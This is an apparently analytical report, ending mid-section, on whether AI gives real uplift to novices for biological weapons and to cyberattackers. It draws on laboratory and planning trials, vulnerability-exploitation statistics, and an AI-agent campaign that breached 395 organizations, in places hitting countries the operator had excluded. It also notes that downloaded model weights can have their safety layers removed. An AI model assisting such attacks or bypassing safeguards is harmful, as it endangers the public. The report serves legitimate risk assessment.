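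Beginners answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and, the researchers report, over 17% with it. That is a large gain, about three and a half times the accuracy, although beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The researchers also say that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported "over 17%".

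People with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% without AI and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%. Everyone doing that task had received the published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. If they are right, AI helps partly by finding the right source, and someone who already has the source gains much less.

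The written results depend heavily on ten people, who knew when they were using AI. A few participants also found questions from two of the question sets online. These problems could have distorted the size of the gain, but they probably don't explain all of it, because very different kinds of question showed a gain. The more important limit is that no participant had to carry out any of the work.

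### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their team at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related field. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

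The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that stand in for the laboratory stages of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

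The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI might therefore have been anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

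The AI group was usually ahead before the end. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier. This difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

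The score of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it looks because the 21 results are far from independent. Everyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the later steps. For each task separately, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

The AI group fell behind only in finishing the cloning task, where the planners had expected AI to help most. In their simulations, they assumed that 58.5% of people would succeed at cloning without AI and 85.5% with it. In the actual study, 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (15.6%).

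Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This is a reasonable best guess, but it doesn't establish that AI helped, because the analysis was unplanned and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

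The results do make it unlikely that AI helped as much with physical work as with written problems. If the gain from the computer-based study had carried over in full, success rates in the laboratory would have risen about three and a half times, which is above the upper end of both ranges. Chan and colleagues rightly warn against comparing such estimates directly, because answering a question and completing a procedure are different achievements. Still, the trial would probably have shown some sign of an effect that large. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes a similarly cautious claim, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect."

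### Nine completions and two explanations

Only nine people completed the core sequence. One explanation is that the bottleneck shifted, because AI got more people through the early steps but couldn't help with a later one, so no more people finished than would have without it. The other explanation is that AI did raise the completion rate, but the trial was too small to detect the increase.

The second explanation is low statistical power, meaning that the trial had too small a chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of people without AI completed the sequence, about a third of the assumed rate. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had only a 36% chance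 of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completions to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions to pass the trial's significance test. Ten completions, twice the internet group's total, would not have been enough. If just two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had more completions than the internet group. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% completion rate.

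The two explanations can both be true. AI might have moved more people up to a difficult step and also helped a few of them past it. The completion counts are too small to show how much each effect contributed. The participants' notebooks and conversations with AI are more informative because they show what people were doing when they failed.

### Wrong choices that looked like clumsy hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of those records for the cloning task. They looked only at the 77 people with AI, and divided the task into a part done at a computer, choosing the materials and the method, and a part done by hand.

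Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested materials, 27 used the wrong ones, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly because their requests included the right materials, but many people had requested several options at once. Since only 12 people went on to succeed, that count had made most failures seem to come from the handwork.

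| Stage of the cloning task (AI group) | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 | 60 of 77 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 of 60 (93%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Also chose the right method | not separated | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| Succeeded | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Both columns show the same number of successes, but they differ in how much better choices or better handwork could add. By the original count, perfect choices would have multiplied successes by only 60/56, or 1.07, and perfect handwork by 4.7. By the new count, perfect choices of materials and method would roughly double successes, and perfect handwork would multiply them by 2.4. Much of the apparent physical barrier was a problem that people could have solved at a computer.

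Hong and colleagues noticed that the models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers about materials for cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope better with poorly worded questions. They suggest that a new trial could therefore find more uplift.

If the 31 people who chose wrongly had been given the right materials and method, fewer than 41% of them might have succeeded. The 29 people behind that figure had each made the right choices, perhaps because they were more careful, understood more biology or asked AI better questions, and such people would probably also be better than average at the handwork. If 41% of the 31 had succeeded, the total number of successes would have risen from 12 to about 25. At 20%, it would have risen to about 18, and if none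 of them could do the handwork, it would have stayed at 12.

Another problem is that the researchers classified people by their last attempt. Someone might have started with the right materials, made a mistake by hand, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. That person would count as having chosen wrongly even though they failed at the handwork, which would make the 41% too high. The figure could also be too low, because someone who found the right materials only in the final week had little time to practice. Even without these problems, 12 successes among 29 people would be consistent with a true rate of about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway, and they write only that the success rate at the handwork "could be as high as 41%."

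The analysis also doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out the internet group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but they used the count that was later questioned because of the notebooks. A recount for the internet group would show whether AI's bad advice left people worse off than searching for themselves. If it did, that would help explain why the AI group was behind only in finishing the cloning task.

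### Anthropic's trials on paper

Anthropic has tested people with several generations of its Claude models, but these trials end with a written plan. Anthropic says participants in the early trials had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had eight to ten people, that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have run such a trial. Zhang and colleagues write that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

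A later series used a harder task. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reports the average failure counts in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column of the table below gives the chance, calculated from those averages, that a protocol would contain no critical failure if all 18 were equally likely and independent.

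| Model | Number of protocols | Average critical failures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 1 in 820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 1 in 136 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1 in 92 |
| Level that Anthropic would consider notable | – | below 1.8 | better than 1 in 7 |

People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group of six. But progress across the models was uneven, since the biologists had more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. This difference may mean little, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

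The protocols have an AND structure, so fewer mistakes did not mean more protocols that would work. The average number of critical failures fell by about a third from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, yet no participant with either model wrote a protocol without one, and the best protocol from each group had two. By the estimates in the last column, that fall makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, though the chance is still under 1%. Further progress could matter more, since an average of 1.8 would raise the chance to about 15%. In reality, some mistakes are probably much harder to avoid than others. If nearly everyone makes the same two, removing the easier ones will achieve little until AI can catch those two as well.

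Anthropic stresses that a flawless protocol would still leave a "significant protocol-to-execution gap," because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by having five teams of three people without the relevant expertise plan an entire attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most for delivery and the least for acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. The teams rated the uplift themselves, and they were poorly placed to notice bad advice about stages they had never carried out.

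Another exercise from the same system card had a beneficial goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Graders ranked two of the three generalist teams above all the specialist teams for both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The ranking suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge when the result is a document, though with only six teams it could be due to chance.

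By September, Anthropic was describing different bottlenecks for different weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For new kinds of weapon, it judged that the limiting factor was rare expert talent, which the model could not yet replace. It reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urged the company to expand its tests with human participants.

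### The missing laboratory trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of a whole pathway with 2026 models. The Active Site trial covered only part of a pathway. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises instead of carrying their results from one to the next.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026, mentions laboratory trials in their early stages. For the release of its Beam model, the company relied on a written exercise in which beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. But comparing two models is weak evidence of how much either one helps beyond a search engine.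 The company also acknowledges that the sample was small and that one outlier affected the results.

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which also tabulated earlier trials, reports a larger study of written plans. Researchers asked people with a little scientific training to plan every stage from acquiring materials to deployment. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as a specialist teacher's. But the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so in biology even good instructions did not lead to a confirmed improvement in the plans.

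### What each view can claim

The main result of the Active Site trial supports the view that the next barrier holds. AI helped beginners make progress, but no more of them finished. A real attacker would also face stages that the trial left out, including acquisition, where Mythos 5's testers reported some of the weakest help. But people who hold this view usually expect the next barrier to be physical, and in the cloning task about half of those who requested materials got stuck on choices they could have made at a computer. AI is getting better at such choices, so this part of the barrier may already be gone.

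People who expect gains to multiply can also cite this trial. If better advice had corrected every wrong choice in the cloning task, and 41% of everyone who requested materials had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. Four of the original 12 also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, about eight of the 25 would have finished the whole sequence, double the original number. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the newcomers are as capable as the original 12. The doubling would also be hard to confirm, because a trial of this size would need 13 completions rather than eight.

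The trial gives less support to the stronger claim that gains at several steps combine into a much larger gain. If AI multiplied success at each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply completions of all three by about 2.9. In Hong and colleagues' model, the estimated factor for completing the core sequence was only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. That range is too wide to rule out some multiplication, but the results show no evidence of it.

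The third group, who think the remaining barriers are weaker than they look, can cite the cell-culture result as evidence. More than half of the beginners without AI managed the task within eight weeks and without a teacher. Experts often say beginners need a teacher for it, because it depends on careful technique and on recognizing healthy cells by eye. The result fits SecureBio's side of the dispute over tacit knowledge, at least for the easier skills. AI also had less to add, since a step that already works 55% of the time has a headroom of only 1.8. Both groups of beginners rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so much of the know-how was available without AI.

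This group can also point to a way to avoid the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by o4-mini, one of the models available in the Active Site trial. Such a robot might have helped many of the participants who chose the right materials. But it would not have helped those who chose the wrong ones, and it would not address the most lopsided result in the trial: of the 76 people without AI, 42 could grow cells but only five could complete the whole sequence.

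## Cybersecurity: did faster discovery of flaws lead to more attacks?

Biological attacks are too rare to show what happens when AI makes one step easier, but cyberattacks happen every day, so records of them can help. Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw in the victim's software. Someone has to find the flaw, write a program that takes advantage of it (an *exploit*), use the exploit to break in, and reach something worth stealing or damaging.

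In 2026 AI made finding flaws much easier. On April 7 Anthropic published details of how well Claude Mythos Preview could find them, and other developers' models soon followed. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a news report on Google's research (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The year therefore works as a natural experiment, an unplanned change that allows a comparison of before and after. Attacks should have risen along with discoveries if finding flaws was the bottleneck, whereas most of the new flaws should have gone unused if the bottleneck was a later step.

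The effect of faster discovery is hard to isolate, because the numbers of reported and exploited flaws were already rising. Submissions to the main American database of flaws grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Greig. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. AI also made several steps easier at once, since models that can find flaws can often write exploits and carry out attacks too.

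### Few of the new flaws led to attacks

The best evidence that exploiting flaws remained a bottleneck comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists of flaws found with AI's help, 1,061 in all. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all software in the first half of the year, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Garrity concluded that the data don't suggest attackers are more likely to exploit a flaw because AI found it.

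The two percentages are not fully comparable, because many of the 495 flaws were published long before 2026 and attackers took a while to use them. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, it is fairer to compare them with other recent flaws. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. They will have exploited some of the others later, so they may have used AI-found flaws up to twice as often as other flaws of the same age. But 14 cases are too few to be sure, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

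Garrity looked separately at Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in other organizations' software so that they could be fixed, announced in April. In May the company reported 23,019 findings. By the time of Garrity's report, 126 of them were in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of software flaws, and attackers had exploited one.

The one exploited flaw should be compared with the 126 published flaws rather than all 23,019, because attackers can't look up flaws that nobody has published. At the general rate of 1.4%, about two of the 126 would be exploited, so a single case is unremarkable. An attacker with a similar model might also find some of the unpublished flaws independently. VulnCheck would learn of such an attack only if somebody noticed it and traced it to the flaw.

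The trend is better evidence. The number of flaws published rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days, close to Garrity's comparison figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The capacity model predicts this pattern if a later step sets the limit.

### A bottleneck, a head start or a delay

Attackers may already have had more flaws than they could use. Before 2026, they were exploiting only a small fraction of the published ones, much as bank thieves once had far more stolen passwords than money mules. If this explanation is right, finding flaws wasn't the bottleneck, at least for criminals who will use whatever works. A state team attacking a well-defended target may need a flaw that nobody has fixed, and those are much scarcer. AI could relieve a real bottleneck for such teams without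 changing VulnCheck's totals much, because a careful team uses few flaws and tries to keep them secret.

Defenders may also have gotten a head start, since Project Glasswing gave them the use of an advanced model before such models were widely available. If defenders are finding flaws first, attackers should have fewer chances to exploit one before it becomes public. There is some sign of this. The share of flaws on VulnCheck's list that attackers had exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity thinks that, for now, access to advanced models helps defenders more than attackers, but the head start will end once attackers have equally good models.

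The low numbers could also reflect a delay. Half of the flaws that VulnCheck added took 80 days or more to go from publication to known exploitation. At the end of June, flaws published after April 11 had been public for less than 80 days, and nearly all the time since Anthropic announced Project Glasswing falls after that date. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears well after a flaw is published. The count of flaws exploited within 31 days was flat, and it partly avoids this problem because it gives old and new flaws the same amount of time. But some attacks from May and June may have been discovered only later.

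VulnCheck's data don't show which of these explanations is right, but they imply different results for the second half of the year. If a later step was the bottleneck and AI couldn't ease it, exploitation should have stayed level. If the cause was a delay or a head start that was running out, exploitation should have risen.

### Attackers made more use of known flaws

At least by Google's count, attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 they exploited in all of 2025 (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives separate figures for *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. The others, called *n-days*, are already public and usually have a fix.

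| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.5 | 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |

Exploitation of known flaws nearly tripled, accounting for more than half of the total increase. Attackers don't need to discover a flaw that is already known, so AI's skill at discovery can't have helped them directly. Instead, turning a public flaw into a working exploit seems to have become easier. Google's researchers think it's possible that attackers are using AI to study published fixes.

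Zero-days are the better measure of whether attackers are using AI to find flaws themselves. The average of 11 a month includes 22 in August. Without August, the average is between nine and ten, hardly more than in 2025. So there was little sign that attackers were finding more flaws with AI until late summer. The August increase could be the beginning of a change or several unrelated campaigns that coincided.

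Google's figures show a rise of about 70% and VulnCheck's a rise of 10%. Part of the difference is timing, since VulnCheck's data stop in June and its baseline is the second half of 2025 instead of the whole year. The lists also differ in coverage. VulnCheck's is much longer, and a third of its new entries concern software for running websites, including many small add-ons. Garrity links an earlier jump in exploited flaws, which began in 2024, to security firms cataloging far more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Such a list can grow because people are recording more flaws, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

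AI discovery can still help attackers indirectly, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Greig describes a case from February in which an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software while doing security research. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Google calls confirmed cases like this an early indicator, not yet a trend.

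The flaws AI finds also tend to be more useful to an attacker than the average flaw. Mascellino reports that half of the flaws Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run their own code on the victim's computer, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of the difference in severity to researchers aiming their AI agents at important systems. Public records don't identify all the flaws that AI found, so some of them are in the comparison group, and the true gap could be larger or smaller. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They grew faster than disclosures as a whole but were still only about 3% of the total.

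### One attacker and 395 organizations

Counts of flaws don't show how many victims each flaw led to. *Agents Gone Wild*, a report by GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, describes a campaign that began on August 31. An attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used AI to develop and test exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organizations use to manage printing. PaperCut's maker had confirmed in late August that attackers were exploiting both flaws and released emergency patches, so this attacker was probably working from known flaws. AI agents then did most of the work of breaking in.

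Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports how far they got:

| Result | Organizations | Share of those breached |
|---|---|---|
| Broken into | 395 | 100% |
| Passwords or other login details taken | 280 | 71% |
| System or network secrets taken | 147 | 37% |
| Full administrative control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The campaign was also fast. The attacker started with an empty workspace, broke into a real victim in under four hours, and had full control of a network two hours later. At one point the agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

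Both sides of the argument can use these numbers. The agents failed to get from a first break-in to full control in 97% of cases, so this later step still limited the attacker. The step has a headroom of about 33, meaning that AI that completed it every time would have given the attacker 395 networks instead of 12. Because the agents had broken into so many organizations, raising the success rate from 3% to 4% would have added about four networks, compared with an average of less than half a network for someone who had broken into 40 organizations by hand.

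The 3% is only a rough success rate, since the agents may not have tried for full control everywhere. The campaign also can't be used to measure uplift, because there is no matching attacker without AI to compare with. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to others. The attacker may not yet have reached the hardest part of making money from the campaign.

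The agents also caused trouble for the attacker, who had listed 28 countries to avoid, most of them in the former Soviet region. GreyNoise found victims in several of the listed countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan. Criminals who hit targets in their own region are more likely to draw the attention of local police, so poorly controlled agents may set off a thermostatic effect sooner.

### More attacks, or cheaper ones

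Two statements by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November seem at first to conflict. On November 3, officials said the discovery of flaws had surged but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

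The PaperCut campaign had 395 victims but added at most two flaws to any list of exploited flaws. So if attackers use AI mainly to hit more organizations through the same flaws, attacks can multiply while the number of exploited flaws stays level.

The later statement, however, is only about attacks that involve AI, and these may have increased without a rise in attacks overall. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now has agents break into the same ten, AI-assisted attacks have gone from zero to ten and the harm is unchanged. Some of the rise is probably this kind of substitution, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because the NCSC also found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, letting them work at a larger scale, and lowering their costs.

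The agency said most of what it had seen was repetition. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Attackers combined software built for testing an organization's own defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

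Making attacks easier to repeat and giving attackers new capabilities affect different terms of the expected-harm formula. Easier repetition mostly increases the number of attempts, one of the four factors in SaferAI's models, and the extra attempts do the most damage to organizations that have left known weaknesses open. A new capability could raise the chance of success even against organizations that have followed all the security advice they were given. Ordinary good practice therefore protects much better against the first problem than the second.

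There is less evidence that AI has given real attackers new capabilities. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that discovering the exploit may have prevented this. Skilled people were developing zero-day exploits long before language models existed, so AI gave this attacker a new capability only if the attacker could not have developed the exploit without it. The case at least shows AI helping an attacker with something scarcer than a published flaw.

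The extra attacks in 2026 don't seem to have come mainly from attackers finding more flaws. AI was helping with later steps, especially exploiting known flaws and repeating break-ins across many victims. Faster discovery probably contributed by adding more flaws to public lists, but nobody has measured how much.

### How completed attacks can stay at zero and then jump

Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated 32-step attack from the UK AI Security Institute, described by Folkerts and colleagues (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its 10 full runs, while Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but if the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred comparisons.

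Going from none to six looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability, but steady improvement at each step can produce the same result. Suppose every step has the same chance of working, and a single failure ends the run:

| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance that 10 runs include no completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 71% |
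| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | almost 0% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% more than doubles how far the agent gets on average, but 10 runs will still usually include no completion. Raising it to 98% increases the chance of finishing from about 1 in 30 to better than even. In this simple model, Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10 corresponds to a success rate of about 98.4% at each step.

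A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that AI is far from completing an attack. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning, because it rises even while the score is still zero.

One very hard step could also produce the jump. If an agent always completes 31 of the 32 steps but never the other one, it scores zero until it learns that step, and then starts finishing. Where the failed runs stop shows which explanation applies. If they stop all over the network, the agent needs to be more reliable in general, but if they stop in the same place, there is a bottleneck. The agents tended to get stuck at spreading between machines and getting data out, so the jump from zero to six probably reflects both better general reliability and progress on those hard steps.

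Newer models have gone further. In early December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw in it, whereas the 32-step test gives every agent a way in. If the models had to find weaknesses in Zero Energy themselves, they combined discovery with the steps that follow it. Testing those steps separately can't show whether a model can do that.

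The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) only a week after saying that attackers' tools offered nothing new. Both statements can be right, because the November one was about the cheap tools that criminals were using and the December one was about the best models in a test. The gap between those tools and the best models gives defenders another head start, which will shrink as cheaper models improve. Simulations can't show how often an attack would succeed against a real company, where staff may notice the intruder and respond.

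### Patching as the defenders' bottleneck

Defenders have their own sequence of steps. Somebody has to find a flaw, check that it is real, report it and write a patch, and then every organization that uses the software has to install the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, so the later steps now limit how quickly defenders can fix them.

Project Glasswing may be finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws opened in May with 1,611 entries, and Garrity found that it had not grown since, even though more than 150 findings had passed the deadline for disclosure. He takes this as a sign that the capabilities were overhyped. But the ledger would also have stalled if thousands of real flaws were waiting to be checked and fixed, or if Anthropic had stopped updating it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the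 23,019 findings people have checked, and how many of those were real.

Some software makers are keeping up better than the ledger suggests. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the core of Linux had patched more than a thousand in a month. For flaws like these, the bottleneck shifts to customers, who have to install the patches. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, reports that many companies take weeks or months to install a patch, and that the old obstacles to fixing software quickly remain.

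Slow patching leaves a company exposed for longer when attackers work faster. Suppose a company installs a patch 30 days after a flaw becomes public and attackers need 20 days to develop an exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to four days, the exposure rises to 26 days, and the company would have to install the patch by day 14 to limit its exposure to 10 days again. American officials now recommend patching within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it or can automate the attack.

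No company can treat every flaw that way. If a team can install 60 patches a month and the number it receives doubles from 60 to 120, it falls another 60 behind every month. But attackers use only a small share of flaws, and Google rated only about 3% of August's new ones as high-risk. If the team could tell which flaws were dangerous, it would need to rush only about four of its 120 patches. This is Goldratt's second step, getting the most out of the bottleneck before paying to enlarge it. Companies seem to be learning it from experience. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of early conversations with clients were about patching faster, and that about 80% are now about rethinking the whole approach.

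However, ranking flaws by severity is becoming less reliable. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros told Alspach that attackers can use AI to combine several flaws, so a backlog of minor ones may add up to a serious weakness. A minor flaw that is open to the internet can also matter more than a severe one behind other protection. To decide what to patch first, a company therefore has to know how its systems connect and keep checking as they change.

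The NCSC's advice in December, as KBY Technologies summarizes it, was to patch within hours and expose less to the internet. Reducing exposure leaves the patching team with fewer urgent fixes, because systems that attackers can't reach from outside can wait longer. It also gives some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet.

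## What a test of one step can and cannot show

Reflection reported two results for its Beam model that look inconsistent. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam got 61% of the questions right, the best score among 13 models. According to SecureBio, 31% is enough to beat the median expert. But when ten people with no background in science used an early version of Beam in Reflection's planning exercise, nine of them scored zero.

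The results are compatible because the tasks require different skills. For each test question, the model had to pick the correct statements from a list. The people writing plans had to know what to ask, notice bad answers and combine the good ones in the right order. Beam's 61% shows that it can often recognize the right answer to a well-posed question, but not that a beginner can get that answer from Beam or would know how to use it.

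A test score also differs from the success rate of people who attempt the step. Biologists who score 31% don't fail at two-thirds of their laboratory work, because at work they can look things up, ask a colleague and try again. An assessor who treated their score as a success rate would give the step a headroom of more than three, when it might have hardly any. So an AI's high score is evidence of higher overall risk only if people without AI often fail at that step, and if some of those who pass it with AI's help can complete the remaining steps.

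### What Beam's low score rules out

An expert marked each plan in Reflection's exercise against 14 pass-or-fail criteria. The ten people using Beam averaged 0.4 points and the ten using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded from these results that neither model offers novices material uplift.

Even without a comparison group that had no AI, the scores limit how large Beam's uplift could have been. If nobody can score below zero, Beam can't have added more than 0.4 points to its group's average. The trial therefore rules out a large average gain for these ten people on this task in five hours.

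That conclusion is harder to extend to novices in general because each group had only ten people. The share of Kimi users who could do as well as the best one might be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. None of the Beam users came close, but the true share who could might still be as high as 31%. Reflection reasonably treated the high scorer as an outlier when comparing averages, but the rare person who does well matters more for misuse risk than the typical one who makes no progress.

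Some of the zeros may also reflect refusals. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biological requests, while most of the other models refused 36% or less. Anyone can download Beam, and Anterola and colleagues point out that people with a model's weights can remove its safety layers. If refusals caused many of the zeros, a version without those layers might help beginners more.

Even a reliable low score rules out a risk only under certain conditions. Attackers must have to complete the step, it must be what stops them today, and they must have no way around it. Each condition can fail:

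- A gang that only wants to destroy a company's data doesn't need to launder money, so AI's inability to help with laundering wouldn't hold it back.
- The Golden Gate Institute judged that setting up the computers behind an attack isn't a bottleneck. A model that was useless at this would leave attackers no worse off.
- A beginner who can't get a plan from Beam might get one from a trained accomplice.

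What a test shows also depends on how many attempts and how much computation it allows. On one DNA design task, Beam succeeded in 82% of its attempts but solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. The second figure should matter more to an attacker who can check the result and start again. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds less than 5% of the time in the simulated network attack, but ten runs are too few to support that estimate, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time. They also note that success rates kept rising as testers allowed more computation, so a low score in a test with little computation may not predict how well an attacker with more would do.

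### Small gains at several steps

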